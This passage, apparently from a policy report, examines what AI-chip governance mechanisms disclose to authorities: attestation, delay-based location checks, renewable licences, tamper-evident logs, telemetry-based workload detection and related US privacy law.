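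The signal can contain less than a full attestation, for instance by leaving out the firmware version. But it must identify the chip that sent it, so that the authority knows which one to investigate, and it needs a nonce or a trustworthy time stamp to prevent anyone from replaying an old message. The authority can therefore draw the same conclusions about purchases, outages and moves as from daily attestations.

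Investigating missing signals may disclose more than the signals themselves do. If 1% of 10,000 chips are offline on an ordinary day, 100 signals will be missing. The authority cannot visit 100 chips every day, so it will ask the operator for explanations, and the operator may have to reveal a repair, a sale or a failed cooling system. A one-week grace period would spare the operator most of these questions, but someone who had opened a chip would then have a week before anyone investigated.

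An hourly signal would expose tampering sooner, but it would also produce 87.6 million records a year and show when each outage happened to within an hour.

The signal could go to the operator's own security staff instead of a government, since they would want to know if a thief had opened one of their chips. That would keep the pattern of outages inside the company, but it would be no use against an operator who tampered with its own chips.

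### Asking permission to connect

Chips that train a large model must exchange data, and each must first confirm that the others are genuine. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure for flexHEG chips, the operator first declares which chips may send data to which others. Each guarantee processor then finds the public keys of the chips on its list, picks a random session key to encrypt its outgoing data, and sends that key to each recipient in a form only the recipient can read.

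Guarantee processors can find the public keys in two ways, which differ greatly in what they disclose. In the first, every processor asks an external authority for permission to send data to the chips on its list. The authority returns the keys with a signed approval and can limit the bandwidth or duration. In the second, the processor looks up the keys in a table stored on site, without asking anyone for permission.

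Under the external version, the authority learns how many chips are about to work together, which ones, and when they will start. Daily attestation shows that an operator has 10,000 intact chips, whereas this procedure would show that 8,000 of them were joined into one cluster on a Tuesday, which strongly suggests a large training run. Petrie and Aarne think such reports could provide a useful level of transparency between states. The reports are close to usage reporting, even though they leave out the content of the work.

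Petrie and Aarne expect that a central external service could also reduce the work of starting very large clusters. If each of 10,000 chips had to send its session key directly to every other chip, the cluster would need almost 100 million separate encryptions to start.

A processor discloses nothing when it consults the local table. The chipmaker would normally supply the table, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia already supports offline checks of this kind. For an agreement between states, they suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own table, so anyone could compare them. The tables would reveal how many chips the factory had made, but need not show who bought them.

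A local table can go out of date, though. If someone extracts a chip's key, the other chips will keep trusting that chip until the operator installs a new table. Until then, the compromised chip could read or imitate the transmissions of any chip that had shared a session key with it. Regular updates, carried in by hand if necessary, would shorten this exposure without the chips sending out any report.

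### Finding a chip by signal delay

An IP address is weak evidence of a chip's location because it is easy to disguise. Signal delay is harder to fake, since no signal travels faster than light. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a nonce and times the signed reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the landmark.

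This gives only a maximum distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds the speed of light, cables rarely run straight and equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. An operator can make a chip look further away by slowing the reply, but cannot make it look nearer. A fast reply can therefore prove that a chip is near a permitted landmark, but a slow one does not prove that it has left.

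The location estimate is coarse. A 4-millisecond reply to a landmark in Frankfurt places the chip within 600 kilometres of the city, an area that includes both Paris and Prague. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, since the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. Petrie and colleagues expect precision at about the level of a country, although a landmark very close to the chip could locate it much more precisely.

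They also point out that a chip can delay its reply to reveal less about its location. If the rule only requires the chip to be within 1,500 kilometres of Frankfurt, it could add 6 milliseconds to its 4-millisecond reply. The circle in which the landmark could place the chip would then have more than six times the area. The chip should aim for the same total reply time each time, because if it added random delays, the landmark could keep the fastest of many replies and recover most of the lost precision.

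Nvidia has built a version of this check. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (December 2025) describes an optional software update that estimates a chip's location from the delay in messages to Nvidia's servers. A company official said it was about as precise as other internet-based location services. The operator has to trust Nvidia with whatever the timings reveal, because Nvidia's servers are the reference points.

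The flexHEG proposal includes a more private variant, in which the chip measures its own distance from the landmark. The chip sends the landmark a nonce without identifying itself, and the landmark signs the nonce and returns it. The chip checks the signature, calculates the greatest possible distance and compares it with the permitted area. It can then sign a claim that it is in a permitted area, without revealing its distance or location.

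The request shows the landmark only that some chip sent it from a certain address. The final claim may still identify the chip to its recipient, because it is normally signed with a device key, but it does not reveal which part of the permitted area the chip is in. If that area were a country with several data centres, this would conceal how the operator had divided its chips among them.

Anonymity also limits the authority's power. Suppose chips go into a restricted mode when they cannot confirm their location. An authority that could recognise each chip's requests could restrict a particular chip by ignoring its requests. If the requests are anonymous, the authority has to answer all of them or none.

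But Petrie and colleagues concede in a footnote that the authority could refuse to answer any request that does not identify its sender. Operators would then have to choose between privacy and working chips, and most would give up privacy. The design cannot prevent this, because the authority runs the landmark. A refusal would put much less pressure on operators if their chips kept running without an answer.

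Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could trust landmarks run by several states. That would help if at least one of those states would answer anonymous requests and had a landmark close enough to the chip. A landmark on another continent could not show that a chip was within 1,500 kilometres of Frankfurt. Signed satellite broadcasts, which Davidad prefers, avoid the problem because the chip makes no request that anyone could refuse.

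### Attestation without a network connection

Some data centres have no internet connection, and others sit behind a data diode that lets the nonce in but does not let the signed reply out. The operator can still run attestation using a local verifier with stored fingerprints, but an outside authority needs some other way to get a result it can trust.

The simplest method is to carry the replies out by hand. The operator can first read the file to confirm that it contains only the agreed fields, but the file would still hold the identity and firmware version of every chip.

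A portable auditor can disclose less. It is a small trusted computer, perhaps no bigger than a USB stick, which the authority prepares and someone carries into the data centre. It sends the nonces, checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints on site. It then reports the result visually, for example by showing a code to a camera in the server room whose feed the authority can see. If only the auditor and the authority can compute the right code, and the code changes each time, the operator cannot fake a pass or replay an old recording.

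One code could cover all 10,000 chips. The authority would learn that every chip had passed without receiving identifiers, addresses or firmware versions. A short code also leaves little room for a hidden channel. The auditor would need to know how many chips to expect, because otherwise the operator could present only the intact ones. If the check failed, the authority would not know which chip was responsible unless the auditor disclosed more or an inspector went to look.

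The camera might disclose more than the code. A wide view of a server room shows the number of racks, the type of equipment and the people who work there, so the operator would want to film only the auditor's display. The authority would also have to know that the room existed and agree on which machines the auditor should check, which may already disclose too much about a secret military site.

The auditor itself needs protection, because such small devices can have flaws that let someone left alone with one take control of it. An inspector could stay with it during each check, but that would make daily checks expensive. A sealed auditor left in the room could repeat the check every day, but the operator would have it for months, and the authority would need good reason to believe nobody had altered it.

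## What do renewable licences reveal?

What the authority learns from a renewable licence depends on how the operator gets the next one. Some designs require a request for every chip, and others require none.

### A licence measured in clock cycles

The idea of licensing AI chips this way comes from two January 2024 reports, one by Kulp and colleagues at RAND and the other by Aarne, Fist and Withers for CNAS. Petrie (2024) turned it into a detailed design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, aiming for the simplest version that a chipmaker could add to existing chips through a firmware update, perhaps within a year.

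Each licence identifies one chip, carries a serial number and sets an allowance, such as 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces a chip's circuits, so the number of cycles roughly measures how long the chip has been running.

After secure boot, the chip searches its memory for a licence. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is plausible and that the regulator's signature is valid. It then records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to a meter that counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and searches for another licence. If it finds none, it does no more work.

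None of these steps needs a network connection, which is why Petrie calls the scheme "offline licensing". But somebody has to apply for the licences, and for chips with no connection, Petrie suggests that the operator collect their identifiers and send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. The regulator could also ask applicants who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for. It would then have most of the information that usage reporting provides, except the amount of use.

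Petrie would not let chipmakers decide who gets a licence, because they might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity. Chipmakers could still distribute the approved licences from their existing servers. That would spare the regulator some technical work, but two organisations rather than one would then hold the list of chips.

Petrie and colleagues also consider requiring a licence only for very large training runs, rather than for everything a chip does, and granting it after the developer has passed an audit. Most operators would never have to apply. Those that did would have to tell the authority about a run before it started, and such plans are among the things a frontier developer most wants to keep secret. A general licence would not reveal these plans, but every operator would need one.

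### How renewals disclose use

Suppose a chip runs at 1.7 gigahertz, or 1.7 × 10⁹ cycles a second. A licence for 10¹⁵ cycles then lasts about 6.8 days of continuous running. If the operator requests a new licence only when the old one runs out, requests 6.8 days apart mean that the chip never stopped, and requests 13.6 days apart mean that it ran half the time.

The same calculation works for a whole data centre. An operator running 10,000 chips constantly would need about 1,470 licences a day. If that number fell to 1,000, the authority could infer that about a third of the chips were off, perhaps because a large training run had ended.

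The meter measures running time, not useful work. It keeps counting while an idle chip is switched on and its clock is running, so the authority cannot distinguish that chip from a busy one. An operator willing to pay for the electricity could hide quiet periods by leaving its chips on.

Other meters would disclose more. O'Gara and colleagues list several that Kulp and colleagues considered, including arithmetic operations, energy and the volume of data passing between chips. A licence for a set volume of data would run out quickly on a chip training a large model as part of a cluster, and slowly on a chip working alone. If a licence set several allowances, the one that ran out first would be a clue to the kind of work the chip was doing. O'Gara and colleagues favour using several meters because an attacker would find it harder to falsify them all consistently, but this added security would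 reduce privacy. Petrie chose clock cycles partly because the aim was only to switch chips on or off.

Renewable licences also reveal restarts, because a chip in Petrie's design loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power. To keep the remainder, it would need permanent memory that the chip could rewrite but the operator could not. So a chip that uses licences faster than one every 6.8 days has probably been restarting.

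Some chips may not have secure memory for the serial numbers of used licences. Petrie would have such a chip generate a new request, containing random data, every time it starts. The operator forwards the request to the regulator, which signs it immediately if the chip is already approved. The regulator therefore learns of every restart. After a power cut, an operator with 10,000 of these chips would have to send 10,000 requests before it could resume full operation.

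Even chips with secure memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. A chip that ran continuously for five years would use about 268 licences of 10¹⁵ cycles. If each licence used up one bit and the chip had 100 spare bits, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover the five years. This limit would help privacy, because longer licences give the authority fewer and vaguer readings.

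### Stockpiling

An operator could try to hide how much it used its chips by requesting a licence for every chip every 6.8 days, whether or not the chip had used up the last one. A chip that ran half the time would receive about 54 licences in a year and use 27. The other 27 would allow six months of continuous running, and the regulator could not cancel them.

Stockpiling unused licences defeats much of the purpose of licensing, which is to let the authority stop a chip by not renewing its licence. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators require proof, signed by the chip, that it has used its existing licences before they issue more. Petrie and Aarne see the same risk with any chip that measures its allowance in cycles, and suggest requiring usage reports.

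Although the scheme is described as offline, the proof gives the authority a reliable record of how much each chip has run, and an operator that withholds the record gets no more licences. Without the proof, the authority would learn much less, because it would see only the timing of licence requests, which the operator can disguise.

A less detailed proof would hide how much a chip is used, but only for a while. The chip could sign a statement that it was no more than four licences behind, without giving the exact number. A chip that ran half the time would fall four behind in about 54 days. The operator would then have to stop requesting licences until the chip caught up, and the authority would see from the pause that the chip was underused.

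### Licences that expire on a date

A licence that expires on a set date prevents stockpiling without measuring anything. For example, a licence valid only for the first week of March can't be saved for April. The operator can request a licence for every chip every week, whether the chip is busy or idle, so the requests don't show which chips are in use.

The authority could issue licences in bulk, without waiting for requests. It would keep a list of the operator's chips and send a weekly batch covering every chip on it. The list would still reveal how many chips the operator had, and changes to it would reveal purchases and sales, but the renewals would reveal nothing more. Bulk issue works badly with metered licences, because idle chips would accumulate unused licences.

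The chip must keep track of the date, which is difficult. According to O'Gara and colleagues, a suitable clock would have to keep accurate time despite changes in temperature and pressure, and resist attempts to slow it down. It might delete the chip's keys if its sensors detected something abnormal. It would presumably also need power while the chip was in a warehouse or on a ship.

Signed time messages from outside are only a partial substitute. A message dated 10 March proves to the chip that the date is 10 March or later, but the operator controls what reaches the chip and could hold back every later message. To limit this, the chip could halt after a set number of cycles without a newer message, but an operator could still leave the chip off for a year, save the messages and then supply them one at a time.

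A nonce would solve this, because the time service would have to sign a number that the chip had just produced. But the chip would then have to send messages out again, and each one would show that a chip was running. A designer who wants to hide when a chip is in use therefore needs a good clock inside the enclosure.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's first design relies on the firmware to check the licence, which gives a skilled attacker a single place to attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block controls an essential function, such as part of the chip's addition or the routing of its data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up only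 about 0.5% of a chip like Nvidia's H100.

Each block needs its own licence and generates a random 128-bit nonce to request one. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the authority, probably through the operator. The authority signs a licence for each nonce. A valid licence adds to the block's allowance, which then falls with every operation the block permits. The allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers on.

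The authority would therefore hear from every chip at every start and every renewal. Some of Petrie's calculations assume one or two licences a day. Petrie also suggests making licences valid for several days, to give operators time to repair a broken connection.

The main version reveals less about a chip's identity than the 2024 design does. A random nonce does not show which chip produced it, and the blocks store no secret key that could identify them. The authority could sign a batch of nonces knowing only which operator sent them.

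But an authority that did this could not keep licences from smuggled chips. A dishonest operator could add the smuggled chips' nonces to its own batch, and the authority would sign them with the rest. The authority could limit each operator to the number of nonces its registered chips should need, but the limit would have to allow for unplanned restarts, and smugglers could use that allowance. Requiring every chip to identify itself would be more reliable, but it would remove the anonymity.

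Petrie's alternative blocks are still identifiable. One kind uses no random numbers and builds each nonce from a permanent block number and a count of the licences used so far, which reveals both the chip and its licence history. Another kind shares a secret key with the authority, which must know which block a request comes from to pick the right key. Petrie recommends putting several kinds in every chip so that no single weakness unlocks all of it, but one identifiable kind is enough to identify the chip.

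Renewals could also reveal something about the work if each block renewed separately and the authority could tell the blocks apart. Blocks that control addition and blocks that route data would use up their allowances at different rates, so the authority might learn which parts of the chip were busiest. Renewing all the blocks together would avoid this.

This design cannot work behind a data diode, because the nonces have to leave the data centre. A thousand nonces come to 16 kilobytes, and ten thousand come to 160 kilobytes. Petrie acknowledges that operators of isolated data centres may worry about data leaking out through the nonces, since random-looking numbers could hide other information.

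Petrie also suggests that later versions could license only particular models or approved workloads. The authority would then need to know enough about what each chip was running to approve it.

### One file for every chip

If all chips accept the same renewal file, none of them needs to request one. The authority signs one renewal and publishes it, and every chip checks the signature with the same public key. The three-monthly firmware update that Petrie and colleagues suggest could work this way. In a variation from Petrie and Aarne, a separate licence sets the oldest firmware version that a chip may run, and this licence doesn't have to identify individual chips. The operator can bring the file in through a data diode or by hand.

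Offering the licence as a downloadable file reveals almost nothing. Whoever hosts the file can record the addresses that download it, but one download can supply a whole data centre, and operators can pass copies to one another. The authority does not learn how many chips, if any, installed the file.

A chip can go on accepting renewals of any licence after someone has disabled its compute cap, so renewal does not reveal the tampering. New firmware may happen to repair the chip if it fixes a software flaw the attacker relied on, but the authority will not find out that the cap had been disabled.

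A shared public licence file does little about theft, since a smuggler can download it as easily as the rightful owner can. It can limit how long an intact chip runs on old rules or flawed firmware. But the authority can use it to stop an intact chip altogether only by no longer publishing it, which stops every other intact chip too.

The authority could make the file more selective by including a list of stolen chips. An intact chip that found its own number on the list would stop. This would require owners to report thefts, but chips not on the list would still disclose nothing.

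A shared file, like a dated licence, needs a trusted clock. If the chip only counted cycles, an operator could collect a year's files while the chip was off and use them in order later. Aarne and Petrie therefore assume that an onboard clock tracks how long each update remains valid.

They also identify a problem that could bring reporting back. Suppose several states must all sign any new rules, but one state alone can extend the old ones, so that a deadlock does not shut down every chip. That state could publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly sign an extension for some of its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed.

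As one remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips attest to their firmware version, which would disclose everything attestation normally does. Even then, a state could hide some chips and say they had been lost in transit. Another remedy is to monitor the signers. Each state would keep its signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would number every file and block the signing of any two that conflicted. They leave the details to further research, but this option is better for privacy because it monitors a few governments rather than everyone who owns a chip.

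### The power to refuse

The power to withhold a licence is a separate harm from disclosure. An authority that published one anonymous licence file every three months would know nothing about any operator, but it could stop every operator's chips by not publishing the next file.

Aarne and Petrie warn that licences for individual chips would give a government substantially more power over individual users. It could let one company's licences lapse while renewing a competitor's. With a shared licence file, it would have to stop both companies' chips, and probably its own, so it would have much less reason to withhold renewal.

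The same precision has a legitimate use. A government trying to evade an agreement might claim that some of its chips were missing after moving them to a secret site. Other states would feel safer if they could be sure that nobody was licensing those chips, but it is hard to prove that no licence exists. Petrie and Aarne, discussing updates, think that proving nobody has signed something would probably require evidence from every device that holds the signing key. If the same is true of licences, it would be the licensing authority that had to disclose information.

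The number of signatures required affects who can refuse a licence. Petrie suggests that two thirds of an approved group of regulators might have to sign each licence, so that a thief with one regulator's key could not forge one. Petrie and colleagues also describe the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of several governments is enough.

If three governments must all sign a chip's licence, any of them can stop the chip, and the operator has to send its application to all three. If one signature is enough, the chip stops only if all three refuse, and the operator can apply to whichever government it trusts most. Requiring only one signature is better for the operator on both control and disclosure, but worse at stopping smugglers, who need only one careless or friendly government.

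A restart can make a refusal to renew a licence take effect sooner. In Petrie's 2025 design, an operator might have several days of allowance left when the authority refused to renew, but a power cut would erase that allowance and the chips could not start again. A chip of the 2024 design would lose only its current licence, and could restart if it had a spare one in memory.

Chips can also lose their licences by accident. Petrie points out that destroying every copy of the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. With a baseline ruleset, a chip that was refused a licence or lost one by accident could still do some permitted work.

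### Short and long licences

Short licences let an authority quickly bring in new rules and stop a stolen chip, but they make more work for operators. The table applies to licences that expire on a set date, with a separate request for each renewal and no licences held in reserve. The averages apply if the authority stops renewing at a random moment.

| Licence period | Requests a year for 10,000 chips | How long a chip runs after the authority stops renewing |
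|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.65 million | 12 hours on average, 1 day at most |
| 1 week | About 520,000 | 3.5 days on average, 7 days at most |
| 90 days | About 41,000 | 45 days on average, 90 days at most |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 6 months on average, 1 year at most |

The last column applies equally to a smuggler and to a lawful operator in a dispute with the regulator, so any licence period that helps one also helps the other. Ninety days may be long enough for a company to challenge a refusal in court, but it also gives someone who stole a chip up to 90 days of use.

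Operators can reduce the risk a little by renewing early. If a company renews its 90-day licences every 45 days, it always has at least 45 days left when a renewal is refused. It can also stagger its renewals, so that the licences for about 111 of its 10,000 chips expire each day and a refusal would shut the data centre down gradually. Because the dates follow a schedule, staggering would not disclose how busy the chips were.

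The licence period may change. In the scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, each update sets its own lifetime. They expect early versions to last perhaps a month, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly, and later ones to last longer. They also think lifetimes might have to shrink again if AI developed so fast that the rules needed frequent changes. An operator that bought chips expecting 90-day licences could later get one that lasted a week.

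How often licences must be renewed affects disclosure mainly when each renewal needs a request. If the authority issues licences in bulk from a standing list, daily licences disclose little more than yearly ones, and a shared public file discloses almost nothing however often it changes. But a shorter period always gives the authority more control. If chips needed a new public file every day and the authority withheld it, an operator would have at most a day to get a court order before its chips stopped, even if it had kept all its secrets.

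## What do readable logs reveal, and to whom?

A readable log can reveal far more than an attestation or a licence request, and the person who opens the log may not be the inspector it was meant for.

### Sealing a log without showing it

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, or hash, often 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

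In a hash chain, each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If an operator edits Monday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one in Tuesday's. To hide the edit, the operator would have to rewrite Tuesday's entry and every entry after it, which would change the hash of the last entry. If the authority already holds the original last hash, it can detect the change by comparing the two. The authority therefore needs to keep only 32 bytes to check the whole record for changes, and those bytes do not reveal what the record contains.

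With a simple chain, an inspector who wants to check one old entry must also see every later entry to link it to the final hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. Suppose a chip writes four entries a day, A, B, C and D, each giving the number of operations it performed in six hours.

1. The chip hashes each entry, which gives a, b, c and d.
2. It joins a to b and hashes the pair to get ab. It does the same with c and d to get cd.
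3. It joins ab to cd and hashes them to get a single root, which it sends to the authority.

Months later, an inspector asks for entry C. The operator hands over C along with the hashes d and ab. The inspector hashes C to get c, combines c with d to get cd, combines ab with cd, and compares the result with the root. If they match, C is the entry the chip wrote that day, and the inspector has not seen A, B or D.

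The method also works for very long logs. A chip that writes an entry every second produces about 31.5 million entries a year, and opening one entry takes only 25 hashes, or 800 bytes.

A hash can give away an entry that has few possible values. If D were a whole-number percentage from 0 to 100, the inspector could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one gave d. The chip can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it. The operator then reveals that number only for the entries it opens. Hashes of training data can have a similar weakness. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could record hashes of the data it used, so that a developer could later prove to an auditor what went into a model. If the chip hashed the data without adding random numbers, a publisher with an identical file of a book could hash it and look for a match.

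A matching root proves that nobody changed the log after the chip sealed it, but not that the entries were true or that the chip recorded everything. For that, the guarantee processor would have to write the entries itself, at fixed intervals, even when the chip was idle. Fixed intervals also stop the number of entries from showing how busy the chip was.

### Shavit's snapshots

Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) was an early proposal to govern AI chips through logs. The chip's firmware would save snapshots of a model's weights at random moments during training. The chip would keep only a hash of each snapshot, while the developer would keep the snapshots themselves and the code and data needed to explain how the model had got from one to the next.

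Inspectors would later collect the hashes from a sample of chips. For each hash, the developer would have to produce the matching snapshot and show which training run it came from. The inspectors could check this by repeating parts of that run. If the developer had no matching snapshot, the inspectors would have reason to suspect an undeclared run.

This division keeps the record on the chip very small. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. In a cluster, each chip would hash only the part of the model in its own memory, and each hash would still be 32 bytes.

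The hashes themselves reveal nothing useful, but to explain them a developer has to disclose almost everything it wants to keep secret, including the weights, the code and the training data. Shavit therefore proposed doing the checks in a computing cluster that both sides trusted, so the inspectors could get a verdict without taking the files away. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, develops a similar idea for treaties. States would set up a data centre they had all verified and use it for computations that kept each side's data private. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules about computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Rival states would still have to agree on a building and its hardware, and send their most valuable files there.

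Later designs are meant to avoid handing over the files. In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor checks the work locally, so the inspector can receive a conclusion instead of the evidence. Other researchers have looked for records that never contain the weights, such as power readings.

Some of the later work does not reduce what an auditor sees. Petrie and Aarne describe projects by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that use TEEs to sign a record of the software and data loaded for a training run. The signatures make the record much harder to fake, but in the simplest version the auditor still reads all of it. Petrie and Aarne add that manual audits could take skilled engineers a lot of time, because a developer might disguise a forbidden workload.

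### What goes into the log

The table lists kinds of log entry from most to least revealing. The first four rows draw on Petrie and Aarne's list of what a guarantee processor could measure.

| What the chip records | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|
| Snapshots of memory | The model's weights, and perhaps data from its users |
| Instructions sent to the chip | The design of the model and how the developer trains it |
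| Traffic between chips | The size and layout of the cluster |
| Performance counters and power draw | When the chip was training, running a model or idle, and sometimes which model |
| Total operations | The size of each run |
| A yes-or-no result | Whether the chip kept to the rule |

Detailed records are also hard to store. Petrie and Aarne estimate that describing the instructions would take about 10 kilobytes a second for each chip, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce a gigabyte a second, or about 86 terabytes a day. No single chip could hold a record that size, so they expect that most checks on large clusters would have to be spread across many chips, each of which might condense the relevant part of the record. Only a few kinds of check, such as counting operations, let the chips keep a compact running summary. Engineers therefore have a practical reason, apart from privacy,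 to summarise where they can, but a summary made for convenience may still keep details that the authority doesn't need.

### Receipts and summaries

Guarantee processors summarise the chips' work by passing receipts to one another. If three chips contribute X, Y and Z operations to a model, the guarantee processors check that X + Y + Z is below a limit L and sign a claim that the model took fewer than L operations. Only that claim leaves the data centre, so the authority does not learn the three numbers, their sum or how many chips took part.

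The record inside the data centre has to be more detailed than the claim, because a single running total would count some work twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If the first chip added the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations, although the two chips had performed only 3,000.

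Each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that could have influenced its data. For a million chips, this list takes up about 30 megabytes. Anyone who read it would know the size of the cluster and how much work each chip had done. Petrie and Aarne suggest attaching the list to results that leave the cluster, so that someone who later combines two results can avoid counting shared work twice. That would undo much of the privacy gained by summarising, unless the list were encrypted so that only other guarantee processors could read it.

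The authority could also learn more by asking repeatedly, if it may choose a new limit each time. It could ask whether a model took less than 10²⁶ operations, then less than 5 × 10²⁵, and so on, halving the range with each answer. Ten further answers would narrow a range of 10²⁶ to about 10²³. The rules should therefore fix the limit in advance and allow only one answer for each model.

Summarising works only if the chip can test the claim, and some claims about a model's safety are too vague to test. Petrie and colleagues accept that in such cases a person may have to read the receipts. The authority's representative would read them in a controlled room while the operator's staff watched, and the representative could take away only what they remembered.

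That would protect the weights, since nobody can memorise billions of numbers. It would give less protection to a developer's best ideas, because an expert could remember an unusual training method after seeing it once. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent might one day read the logs and pass on only its conclusion. Petrie and Aarne would run such a model locally, so that the developer could be confident nothing else was leaving. But if the conclusion were that the developer had broken a rule, the authority would presumably want to see why before imposing a penalty.

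False alarms could also force a developer to open its logs. Some checks look for patterns typical of forbidden work, which permitted work will sometimes match. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could build a small, harmless example that sets off the same alarm, which would show that the check was at fault without revealing the real work.

### What fine-grained readings give away

Counters and power readings can reveal what a chip is doing even though they contain no data from the model. Household electricity meters raised the same issue earlier, because appliances draw power in different patterns and frequent readings can show when people get up, cook and go out. In 2018 a US federal appeals court held that Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search when its utility recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes. The court found the search reasonable, but warned that it might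 decide differently if the readings were more frequent or easier for the police to get.

Similar readings can reveal whether an AI chip is training a model. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine of the readings that Nvidia's chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs of 162 different workloads across nine types of chip, and trained a classifier to tell whether each run was training a model. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, and did almost as well with only five seconds of readings.

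These readings involve no access to weights, training data or settings, so Rahman and Tajdari call them privacy-preserving. That is accurate for the content, but a year of readings from every chip in a data centre would show when each training run began, how long it lasted and how many chips it used, which is most of what usage reporting would disclose.

The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that involved no training. At that rate, 10,000 such runs would produce roughly 300 false alarms, and the operator might have to open more detailed records to clear them up.

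An inspector can get similar information without relying on the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was recognisable mainly by a brief drop in power when the chip updates the model's weights, because this step moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic.

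The probe took ten million readings a second, but the classifier worked nearly as well with only one reading in 256. Recording less often would not hide much unless the readings were very sparse. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, so it isn't clear how well the results apply to other hardware. Using the probe would also require access to the building, and probably constant supervision there.

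Readings can identify particular models too. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, measured the power and temperature of an Nvidia A40 data-centre chip about seven times a second for two minutes at a time. They recorded eight public language models and eight vision models 100 times each, and identified the model family correctly 95% of the time for language and 91% for vision. They could also work out how many layers a model had from the same kind of recording.

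Identifying a secret model would be harder than this test, because the classifier chose from a short list of published models it had already seen. But the readings came from ordinary user software, and the scenario involved a stranger renting part of the same chip. Chaudhuri and colleagues reported the weakness to Nvidia, which replied that customers should turn these readings off for sensitive work, including confidential computing. If an authority required chips to log power and temperature, hospitals and banks would have to keep a record that the chipmaker advises them not to expose.

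Logs of a chip's instructions could reveal what people type. Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a small routing network chooses which parts of the model handle each word or piece of a word. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from those choices. Petrie and Aarne point out that a developer cannot list such a model's operations in advance, because they depend on the input, so the chip would have to log each operation as it happened. A log that showed the routing choices could expose a conversation even if it contained none of the text.

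### Who can demand the log

US law may treat the same log differently depending on who holds it. Under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches generally does not protect information that people hand to a company. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records and lists of dialled telephone numbers, so officials could obtain both without a warrant.

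The Court has since made an exception for location data. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it held that the police carried out a search when they obtained a phone company's records of where a man's phone had been. It extended that ruling in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), where the police had asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of a robbed credit union. The government argued that the records covered too short a time to matter and that the user had chosen to share them with Google. The Court rejected both arguments in a 6–3 decision. The police can still obtain location histories, but doing so now counts as a search (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*).

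A chipmaker that stored a data centre's logs would probably be closer to the bank's position, because both location cases rest on how much a phone's movements reveal about a person's private life, and a company has no such private life. A US agency could then demand the logs from the chipmaker, and the operator might not find out. The operator would have a better argument if its chips would not run without sending logs, since the Court gave weight to whether people had truly shared the data. The case for protection would also be stronger if the logs revealed users' conversations, because the Court compared location history to emails and documents, which people reasonably see as their own even when Google stores them.

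An operator that keeps its own logs is better placed to resist a demand for them. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand. Owners who refused could be arrested on the spot, with no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court objected to that lack of review but left in place the owners' duty to keep the registers. By the same reasoning, a law could require an operator to keep a log, but the operator could normally contest a demand to open it before being punished for refusing.

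An exception lets inspectors enter businesses in closely regulated industries with fewer safeguards. The Court in *Patel* counted only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car scrapyards. A government that wanted surprise inspections of chip logs would probably argue that AI computing also qualifies.

One argument for surprise inspections is that a business could falsify its records while it waited for a hearing. A hash chain or Merkle tree largely removes that problem. The authority holds the root and the operator holds the log, so the operator can't change an entry unnoticed, even during months in court. The operator could still destroy the log, but the authority would know.

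Congress has already decided who may read a similar log in cars. Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which saves information such as speed and braking in the seconds around a crash. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, that data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Others need that person's consent or a court order to retrieve it, with exceptions for purposes such as federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic research. The Act covers only data held in the recorder, not other data a connected car sends to its maker.

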